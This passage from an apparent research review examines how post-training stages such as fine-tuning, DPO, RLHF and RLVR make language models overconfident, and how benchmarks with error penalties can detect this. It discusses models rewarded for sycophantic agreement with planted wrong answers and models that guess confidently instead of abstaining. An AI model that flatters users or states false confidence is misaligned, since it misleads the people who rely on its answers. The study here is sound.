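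They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which itself increases agreement between samples. Sampling can still be useful for some assistants, since Matta and colleagues found it better calibrated than stated confidence for a Qwen reasoning model. But a company that sets its error checks using a base model or an older assistant can't assume those checks will still work on a new assistant.

### Which stage does the damage

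Post-training has several stages, and comparing only the first model with the last can't show which stage matters. A few developers have released the model after each stage. Huang and colleagues tested Tülu 3, whose developers started from LLaMA-3.1-8B and applied supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then RLVR. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

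| Stage | High-confidence errors | Share of high-confidence answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 12% |
| RLVR | 852 | 13% |

Answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so length can't explain the increase. Most of the added errors appeared during supervised fine-tuning and DPO. RLVR added another 231, but it also increased the number of confident right answers, so the error rate among high-confidence answers hardly changed.

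Answer length also distorts this comparison for a family of models built from Mistral-7B. The number of errors above 95% probability went from 186 in the base model to 13 after supervised fine-tuning and 655 after DPO. Supervised fine-tuning also lengthened the average answer from 3 tokens to about 11, because the model now wrote whole sentences. Ordinary words such as "The" or "official" often have less than 95% probability, since the sentence could have been worded differently. They lower the length-normalized average even when the model gives the name a high probability, so the drop to 13 is not reliable evidence of improvement. After DPO the answers were longer still, at 29 to 41 tokens, but far more of them passed 95%.

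Semantic confidence ignores wording, so it doesn't have this problem. Nakkiran and colleagues used it on three closely related models, also built from Mistral-7B. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. The two studies differ on how much supervised fine-tuning harms calibration, but in both, preference training adds to the overconfidence.

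#### Training on correct answers

Ma and colleagues give the clearest view of RLVR during training. In their run on Qwen3-8B, average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, or from a standard deviation of roughly 8 percentage points to 3. By the end, the model gave nearly the same high confidence to every answer, which leaves less room for a lower score to indicate a mistake.

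Ma and colleagues started this run from a post-trained model, Qwen3-8B, rather than a base model. Before this training, Qwen3-8B had an average ECE of 0.435 over five mathematics benchmarks, so their result shows what additional RLVR does to an assistant that is already overconfident.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with RLVR on tasks where the model reasons and then picks a label. Both methods improved accuracy over the starting model, and RLVR improved it more. The supervised model was much better calibrated, even on data unlike its training data, while the RLVR model stayed overconfident.

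#### A controlled comparison on Qwen3-4B

Each training stage of a released model uses different data, so changes between stages could come from the data instead of the method. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) removed that difference in *Know When You're Wrong* by training three copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data for 1,600 steps each, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with RLVR and one with DPO. They averaged the results over seven benchmarks. For multiple-choice and yes/no tasks, they measured confidence as the rescaled probability of the chosen label. For the other tasks, they used a Yes/No version of the True/False check.

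| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| RLVR | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning did much better than the other two methods on both calibration measures. RLVR and DPO both lowered ECE, and RLVR left AUROC almost unchanged. Only DPO made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, most of all on GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The results for RLVR and DPO are therefore not as bad as the paper's summary suggests when it describes both as degrading the reliability of confidence.

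Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. This explanation fits the RLVR results fairly well. For DPO, ECE fell by 4.6 percentage points and accuracy rose by 3.1, so higher accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to ordinary post-training. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, which may have done much of the damage to its calibration before the experiment began. The training data also covered the same seven tasks as the test, including the question of whether an answer was correct, so the supervised model had direct practice at judging its own answers, which general instruction tuning doesn't usually provide.

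### Results that complicate the story

If rewards make models overconfident, rewarding agreement with falsehoods should be especially harmful. Sahoo (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* by rewarding sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model gained one point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost one for contradicting it, and gained up to half a point more for confident language. A control model received supervised fine-tuning on correct trivia answers.

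Calibration was similar across the three models on 1,000 MMLU questions, with an ECE of 0.097 for the untrained model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the sycophantic one. The difference between the first and the last was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), as chance alone would often produce a gap that large.

A rise as large as the average in the MMLU experiment is very unlikely, given the 95% intervals of 0.075 to 0.126 before training and 0.082 to 0.135 after. A rise of 0.02 or 0.03 could have gone undetected. Training also lasted only 750 steps, and Sahoo suggests that the model resisted it. Before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts. Like the two Qwen experiments above, this one started from a post-trained model, although the paper calls it a base model.

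Models that handle images don't follow the pattern consistently. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families on questions about pictures, before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy and average confidence both rose. Calibration got worse on some datasets but improved on more.

Some text-only assistants are also well calibrated on some tasks. Xie and colleagues tested GLM-4, a nine-billion-parameter assistant, without further training. Its ECE was 0.025 on common-sense questions and 0.016 on a sentence-completion test, but 0.315 on trivia without any reference text. Good calibration on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence that the same model will be well calibrated when it has to recall facts.

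Reasoning models are the most important possible exception, because most leading models now reason before they answer. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) conclude, as their title states, that *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. As described earlier, Müller and colleagues found that letter probabilities measured after reasoning were often well calibrated in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 but concentrated on one letter in other models. How a model reasons and how testers measure its confidence may matter more than whether it reasons.

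### Current frontier models

Outside researchers can't run this comparison on the leading companies' newest models, because the companies don't release the base versions. The companies could run it themselves, but the public reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed give no calibration figures.

Outsiders can still vary the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 MMLU questions with an answer already filled in. In one version the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and in the other it was part of the user's message. They then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. GPT-5.2 was more confident when the answer appeared to be its own:

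| How they measured confidence | Increase in confidence | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| True/False check | 7.6 points | 0.077 |
| Stated percentage | 11.2 points | 0.087 |
| Phrase from a list | 22.2 points | 0.113 |

An answer is no more likely to be right because the model gave it, so GPT-5.2's confidence can't be calibrated in both versions. The six open models showed the same bias, averaging 16 to 27 points depending on the method. This suggests that closed assistants share at least one fault with open ones, but it doesn't show what GPT-5.2's confidence was like before post-training.

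Post-training may harm calibration less in larger models. In each of the three open model families in the MMLU experiment, the larger model's ECE rose at most about half as much as the smaller one's. From base model to assistant with its template, ECE rose by 0.052 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.100 for the 8B version. Extending this trend would predict little damage in much larger models, but the trend may not hold at that size.

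Part of the trend is arithmetic, however, because an overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate, and larger models make fewer errors on MMLU. When Nakkiran and colleagues compared overconfident models of different accuracy, they found little relation between accuracy and calibration error beyond this ceiling. A frontier model that gets 95% of a test right can have an ECE of at most 0.05 from overconfidence, even if it is certain of every answer. Testing whether it is better calibrated than smaller models would require questions that it often gets wrong.

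## Why training on rewards makes models overconfident

Base models are usually well calibrated on questions they answer directly, although their developers don't aim for this. Developers train them to reduce log loss, which penalizes misplaced confidence, but most rewards used in post-training don't penalize it.

### Why predicting text produces calibration

Suppose a base model gives its favourite answer 70% on many questions, counting every wording of that answer, and the favourite is right on only 60% of them. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a simple change would lower the model's loss. Whenever its confidence is 70%, it could move probability from the favourite to the other answers until the favourite has 60%. The loss would rise by ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154 on questions where the favourite is right, and fall by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288 on the rest:

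average change = 0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023

Training should already have made such an easy improvement, so a well-trained base model should not have this kind of miscalibration. The full argument has three steps, with different degrees of support:

1. A model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no rule of the form "when confidence is 70%, change it to 60%" would lower its log loss on them. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for any model and any way of grouping answers by meaning.
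2. A base model has already made nearly every improvement that is easy for it to learn. This is an assumption. Błasiok and colleagues proved a related result: if small networks can represent an adjustment, then the best-fitting network from a slightly larger family has little to gain from it.
3. Changing its confidence in an answer is easy for the model. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting at the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make the adjustment if it has access to the model's current probability of ending up with its favourite answer. They don't prove that training would find that circuit.

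The argument therefore applies only if the training uses log loss, the questions resemble the training text, and the model can predict from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer, even if it can't identify the right one. A model that reasons through a hard problem often can't make this prediction, because its answer depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet.

To test that last condition, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-on networks to predict the answers of Qwen2.5 base models to school mathematics problems, using five model sizes and three answer styles. Where the add-on predicted the answers badly, the model tended to be badly calibrated. The pattern fits the theory, but it comes from 15 cases in one model family. Most of the bad cases involved step-by-step reasoning, which could harm calibration in some other way.

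Training on log loss alone doesn't prevent overconfidence, since image classifiers also train on it and often become overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference between classifiers and language models to when training stops. Developers of language models usually stop before the loss on new text rises, while developers of classifiers often continue as long as the error rate falls. Supervised fine-tuning also uses log loss, but often on a small dataset that the model sees several times. That may be why Tülu 3 made more high-confidence errors after this stage, before any training on preferences or rewards.

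### What changes when the objective is reward

With RLVR's reward of 1 or 0, the expected reward on a question is the total probability of the correct responses:

J = Σ p(y), with the sum running over all correct responses y

Ma and colleagues argue that, unless the objective also rewards entropy (variety in the output), the best solution puts all the probability on one correct response. J is linear in the probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, where one response has probability 1. But their appendix shows that J also equals 1 however the probability is divided among correct responses. So when several responses are correct, the objective allows this collapse but doesn't require it.

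A model that reached J = 1 on every training question would be certain and always right, and so perfectly calibrated, on those questions. Overconfidence appears on other questions. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a network's logits changing gradually as the question changes, so that the model stays nearly certain on similar questions even though the correct answer can change abruptly.

Overconfidence can also arise on the training questions if the model can't tell some of them apart. Suppose answer A is right on 60% of a group of such questions and answer B on the other 40%. If the model gives A with probability q and B otherwise, its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 100%. Log loss is lowest at q = 60%.

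| Probability of A | Expected reward | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 99% | 0.598 | 1.85 |

When a model is rewarded for correct answers, its expected reward is the accuracy of its sampled answers, which is highest only when it puts all its probability on the answer most likely to be correct. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and A is correct 60% of the time. Training that raises the model's probability for A from 60% to 99% increases expected accuracy by almost eight percentage points but nearly triples the expected log loss.

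Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B without a penalty for moving away from the original model. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. The paper's results table lists the rise in PCE described earlier, from 0.312 to 0.362, as the average over these benchmarks. On AIME 2024 alone, PCE rose from 0.431 to 0.505. Under the paper's formula, PCE can't be larger than ECE, but the reported averages are, so they probably cover only the overconfident bins. If so, confidence exceeded accuracy by more in those bins after training, even though ECE fell.

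### A penalty for leaving the original model

RLHF usually includes a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the one it started from. Write π₀(y) for the original probability of response y, π(y) for the new one and r(y) for the reward. Training then maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum as follows:

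1. Add a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1), which makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Set the slope with respect to each π(y) to zero: r(y) − β[ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0.
3. Rearrange: ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant.
4. Take exponentials: π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that any other π falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from the optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula for this optimum to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to work on control theory from the 2000s.

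Suppose a model gives an answer with 60% probability and the answer is right 60% of the time. A reward model scores it 1 point above the alternative, whether or not it is right, and β is 0.5. The odds of the answer start at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Training multiplies them by exp(1/0.5) = 7.39, which raises them to 11.1, a probability of 92%. The answer is still right only 60% of the time, so log loss rises from 0.67 to 1.05.

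The reward doesn't have to be biased for this to happen. Consider again the questions that the model can't tell apart, with a reward for correctness only. If the more common answer is right with probability p, its average reward exceeds the other answer's by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Starting from a calibrated model, the penalized optimum gives these probabilities:

| Original probability and accuracy | New probability, β = 0.5 | New probability, β = 0.1 |
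|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 92% |
| 70% | 84% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 98% | 99.996% |

The model becomes overconfident in every row of the table, and a weaker penalty makes the overconfidence worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. The table shows the optimum of the objective, which actual training only approximates, so the results of a given run may differ.

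*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that such a penalty avoids collapse, in the sense that every response that was possible before keeps some probability. This gives little protection against overconfidence, since the less likely answer in the bottom right cell keeps a probability of only 0.004%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more useful account, in which maximizing expected reward creates the pressure to concentrate probability and the penalty only opposes it.

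The proof by Nakkiran and colleagues also adjusts probabilities by multiplying them by an exponential factor. If reward training has raised an answer's probability from 60% to 92% without improving accuracy, undoing the change would lower log loss, but reward training doesn't push the model to undo it. Their theory allows for a calibrated model after reward training but gives no reason to expect one.

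### Reward models that favour confident wording

The reward model used in RLHF may give higher scores to confident language. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by adding a confidence score to responses from a standard set of preference pairs. They compared two copies of the same response, one with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. Reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when the response was the worse one in its original pair. A model trained with DPO showed the same bias when the researchers used its probabilities as rewards.

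If a model expresses high confidence in 30% of its wrong answers before training on rewards, and doing so earns an extra point of reward, the formula above with β = 0.5 implies that training to the optimum raises that share to 76%.

Leng and colleagues also tested whether the bias causes overconfidence. They trained Llama3-8B twice with PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. One run used the original reward model, and the other used a corrected version trained to favour high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence when the model answered without reasoning first.

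| Questions | Before RLHF | Original reward model | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.895 | 0.839 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.027 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.222 | 0.121 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.399 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.497 | 0.479 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.495 | 0.385 |

The corrected reward model gave a lower ECE on all six sets. Accuracy differed by no more than three percentage points between the two runs, so that difference can't explain most of the drop in ECE. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias affects the trained model's stated confidence.

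A third run used the original reward model without requesting confidence scores during training. Its ECE was lower than before RLHF on four of the six sets, although the paper describes ordinary PPO as harming calibration. The reward model's bias seems to harm calibration mostly when the training responses contain confidence scores.

Newer reward models have a similar fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader on a prominent benchmark. They compared the models' scores for answers beginning "The answer is…" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". A good reward model should favour the hedged version when the answer is wrong, but all five significantly favoured the direct one. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

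None of this can explain overconfidence after RLVR, which has no reward model.

### Preference margins without a limit

The loss used in DPO creates a different pressure. For a preferred response and a rejected one, let Δ be the amount by which training has increased the log-probability of the first relative to the second. The loss on the pair is ln(1 + exp(−βΔ)), and its slope is

−β / (1 + exp(βΔ))

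Huang and colleagues point out that this slope is negative for every finite Δ, so a wider margin always lowers the loss. The slope's magnitude shrinks as the margin grows, to less than 1% of β once βΔ reaches 5, but it never reaches zero. For the same reason, an image classifier's logits keep growing after it gets every training example right.

The slope alone doesn't prove that the model becomes confident in false answers. Δ can also grow because the rejected response becomes less likely and the lost probability goes to a third response. The margin also has a limit if the preferences conflict. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. The loss is lowest when βΔ = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. But with β = 0.1, even this margin multiplies the odds of A against B by 58. If the original model gave A and B 50% each, A ends up with 98%, although only 60% of annotators preferred it.

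Huang and colleagues continued training an assistant version of Mistral-7B with DPO for ten epochs, then repeated the run with a ceiling on the margin.

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 8 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between top two logits, standard DPO | 3.61 | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| High-confidence errors, standard DPO | 1,630 | 2,409 | 2,137 |
| High-confidence errors, with ceiling | 1,591 | 1,559 | 1,480 |
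| ECE, standard DPO | 0.282 | 0.391 | 0.410 |
| ECE, with ceiling | 0.279 | 0.332 | 0.363 |

The ceiling stopped the rise in high-confidence errors, which supports the idea that growing margins cause them. But ECE still rose by 0.084 with the ceiling, while accuracy stayed at 47.6%, so margins can't be the whole explanation. The model already had about 1,615 high-confidence errors before the experiment, and the first epoch of standard DPO added only about 15; most of the increase came in later epochs, which repeated the same data.

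The effect also varies between models. In Qwen3-8B, the gap between the top two logits didn't grow excessively under standard DPO, and the ceiling made almost no difference.

### Guesses that cost nothing

Damani and colleagues blame overconfidence on the reward used in RLVR, which is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and the same for a wrong answer as for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p, while abstaining gets 0, so the model does better to guess even when it has only a 5% chance of being right. Many benchmarks have the same flaw. If wrong answers scored −1 instead, the expected reward for answering would be p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and the model would do better to abstain whenever p was below 50%.

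This explains why a model would stop abstaining, but not why it would report high confidence, since it could guess and report a confidence of 5%. Yet the RLVR model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA did report high confidence. After training, its accuracy was 63% and its ECE was 0.37, the same ECE it would get by reporting 100% confidence every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

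On six other datasets, RLVR raised the base model's accuracy from 53% to 54% and the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.40 to 0.46. Accuracy barely changed, so the higher ECE reflects higher confidence. The run had no reward model and no KL penalty, so a reward that favoured confident wording can't have caused the increase.

### When concentration is overconfidence

The arguments about concentration concern how often a model gives an answer, which can differ from its estimate of how likely the answer is to be true. The two are closely linked in a text predictor, because log loss scores each probability as a forecast. When a model is trained on rewards, its probabilities describe what it does, so it can give the same answer every time without estimating that the answer is certain to be true.

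| Before training | After training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct wordings of one answer, 25% each | One of the wordings, 100% | Less varied output |
| Ten digits, 10% each, when asked for a random digit | The digit 7, 90% | Biased output |
| Answer A, 60%, and right 60% of the time | Answer A, 92%, and right 60% of the time | Overconfidence, if this probability serves as the confidence |

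Grouping samples by meaning identifies the first case, because semantic confidence is 100% before and after training. In the second case, no digit is more correct than another, so the question can't be used to measure calibration.

In the third case, whether a model counts as overconfident depends on whether people treat agreement among its samples as confidence. Suppose the model gives answer A in 92% of samples but states a confidence of 60%, and the stated confidence is calibrated. Anyone who treats the 92% as its confidence will find it overconfident. The two measures can differ in real models. *B-score* (2025) compares how often models pick an answer in separate conversations and in one long conversation. On random and subjective questions, GPT-4o's stated confidence was nearly the same for different answers to the same question, so it gave almost no indication of which answers the model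 picked too often.

Some of the rise in confidence that Ma and colleagues measured during RLVR may therefore reflect a loss of variety. They calculated confidence from the token probabilities of whole responses, so it also rises when the wording of the reasoning becomes more predictable. But training also changed the confidence that the model stated. When the model had to state its confidence, its accuracy over the five benchmarks rose from 46% to 57%, while the ECE of its stated confidence fell only from 0.435 to 0.372. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence must have risen from about 90% to 95%. AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53, so stated confidence also became less useful for finding errors.

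In that run, as in the one by Damani and colleagues, the training prompts included no request for a confidence figure and the reward didn't depend on one. The mathematics of reward maximization explains why such a model gives the same answer more often, but it is an open question why the model's stated confidence in that answer also rises.

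## Designing tests that catch confident errors

Most benchmarks, like the reward in RLVR, give a wrong answer the same score as no answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. To catch confident errors, a test has to score them lower than abstentions, or record the model's confidence as well as its answer.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. The paper describes two hypothetical models that are the same except that, when unsure, model A says so and model B guesses. B has higher accuracy because some of its guesses are right, but A is the model people can trust.

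Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, however unsure the model is.

Their main example compares two OpenAI models on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA:

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
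| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Given only the question, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave 3.7 times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, so its lower accuracy before came from abstaining, not from knowing less. It also tended to abstain on questions it would have got wrong. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer but on only about 9% of its forced guesses, which covered another 62% of the questions and added 5.8 points of accuracy.

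The same incentive can stop developers from adopting a safeguard. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four models. Each model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The error rates below are calculated from the scores they published for penalties of 0 and 1.

| Model | Correct, without → with the check | Wrong, without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
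| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed a third of Claude Opus 4.5's errors and about two thirds of the other models' errors. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

Most people look at accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations.

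### A penalty that sets a threshold

Penalizing errors removes the incentive to guess, and the size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L.

1. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L.
2. This is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L).
3. Writing t for that threshold and solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t).

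With a penalty of 1, answering raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above 50%. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9.

The two models from the first section, which each answered eight of ten questions correctly, show what such a test can detect. One had 80% confidence in every answer and the other 99%. If each answers only when its confidence is above the threshold, their average scores are:

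| Threshold | Penalty | 80% model | 99% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 19 | 0 | −3.0 |

The overconfident model scores worse only at thresholds of 90% and 95%. In general, a threshold exposes overconfidence only if it lies between the model's accuracy and its confidence. A test with a penalty of 1 can't distinguish these two models. A test for errors made with more than 95% confidence needs a penalty of at least 19.

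Tests with high penalties need many questions. With a threshold of 99%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 99. A model with a 99% chance of answering each question correctly should make ten errors in 1,000 questions, but it could easily make five or fifteen by chance, for an average score of +0.5 or −0.5.

Human exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the scoring rule, an approach they call an open rubric. If the question doesn't specify whether to give a best guess or only reliable answers, either policy could be reasonable. Stating the rule lets the same model guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large.

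In their experiments they mostly used an equivalent version of the rule, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. The expected score for answering is then p, so answering still scores better on average than abstaining only if p is above t. They consider this version easier to understand. For example, if abstaining gets 75% credit, a model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

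### From many thresholds to the Brier score

A single threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. Testing every threshold from 0 to 1 amounts to measuring the Brier score.

Suppose a model has confidence q in an answer and gives it whenever q is above t. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For thresholds below q the model answers and scores c, and for thresholds above q it abstains and scores t. The average over all thresholds is

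∫₀^q c dt + ∫_q^1 t dt = cq + (1 − q²)/2

Because c is either 0 or 1, c² equals c, and the right-hand side can be rewritten as

average score = (1 + c)/2 − (q − c)²/2

The last term is half the squared difference between confidence and outcome. The average score over a test is therefore (1 + accuracy)/2 minus half the Brier score, where accuracy is what the model would achieve if it answered every question. The 80% model scores 0.9 − 0.08 = 0.82, and the 99% model scores 0.9 − 0.098 = 0.802. A model that always abstains scores 0.5.

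The gap between 0.82 and 0.802 is small for such a large difference in confidence, so reporting accuracy and the Brier score separately is better than reporting only their combination.

The choice of scale matters once a test averages over thresholds. Averaging the version with penalties gives a score of q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's confidence. A wrong answer scores −3.6 at 99% confidence and −8.2 at 99.99%. The score has no lower limit, just as log loss has no upper limit. This version gives more weight to high thresholds, which suits a test of extreme overconfidence. Both averages are strictly proper. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites the more general statistical result that proper scoring rules are weighted mixtures of such single-threshold scores.

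Testers who already have a confidence figure for each answer can compute these averages directly, without asking the question again at every threshold. Stating thresholds to the model is a separate test of whether it follows the rule when deciding to answer or abstain.

### Whether models obey a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues stated the rule to the four models in the table above, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. In all but one case, a higher penalty made the models abstain more. Announcing a penalty of 1 also raised all four models' scores under that penalty. GPT-5 improved from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22, while Gemini 3 Pro rose only from 0.43 to 0.46.

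The models still didn't abstain enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by refusing every question. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The low scores could also mean that a model estimates its chance of being right reasonably well but fails to compare that estimate with the threshold.

The agreement check also improved every model's score once the question stated the rule, even with no penalty for errors. In that case the rule was never to abstain, so the researchers changed the check to pick the better of the two answers instead of withholding both. The result shows that a safeguard can be adapted to the stated rule, but the original check would still have lowered accuracy.

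Moon tested whether models follow the threshold itself or only react to the wording around it. The study used 12 versions of four openly documented models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to the prompt raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%.

The threshold had almost no effect. With that line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, though abstention was already above 90% and had little room to rise. Without the line, it had plenty of room to rise but fell by 5.5 points. On an average of 13.5% of questions, and up to 40% for one version, the models also made decisions that no fixed belief could justify, such as declining to answer at one threshold and then answering at a stricter one.

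Moon then gave the models the probability that they would otherwise have to estimate. Each prompt included the model's own earlier answer and the chance that it was correct, and the model had to either give that answer or abstain. If the stated chance is 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means that decisions don't depend on the rule and 1 means that they follow it exactly. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt presented the same choice without any question or answer.

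Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better at this task, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three points. A model can therefore apply the rule to a number it is given and still fail to apply it to its own uncertainty.

Training on a stated threshold doesn't reliably solve this. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at 30%, an easier threshold it hadn't seen in training. At 75% it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to over 93%.

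Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and tested it at 65% and 85%. In one comparison, half the runs used a penalty that matched the stated threshold and half used a fixed penalty. Neither matching the penalty nor the other changes they tried gave consistent gains. Each run used only 504 questions, so longer training might work better.

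A separate component that estimated whether each answer was correct, and released it only if its score was above the threshold, did better than a filter based on the original model's True/False check. On TriviaQA, it raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, it also beat the filter but still scored worse than always abstaining.

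The frontier models in the *Nature* paper clearly responded to the threshold more than Moon's small models did, but none of these studies found a model that followed it closely. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model abstains on the questions it is likely to get wrong. Testers should vary the threshold, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and report whether the abstention rate rises with the threshold.

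### AA-Omniscience and its denominator

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced the best-known ongoing test that penalizes errors. The test asks factual questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is a penalty of 1 per error, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

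Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0 when the test launched. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. The real improvement is larger than the difference between these scores, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered 22% of the questions incorrectly. It abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 10%.

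Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which divides the wrong answers by all the replies that were not correct:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

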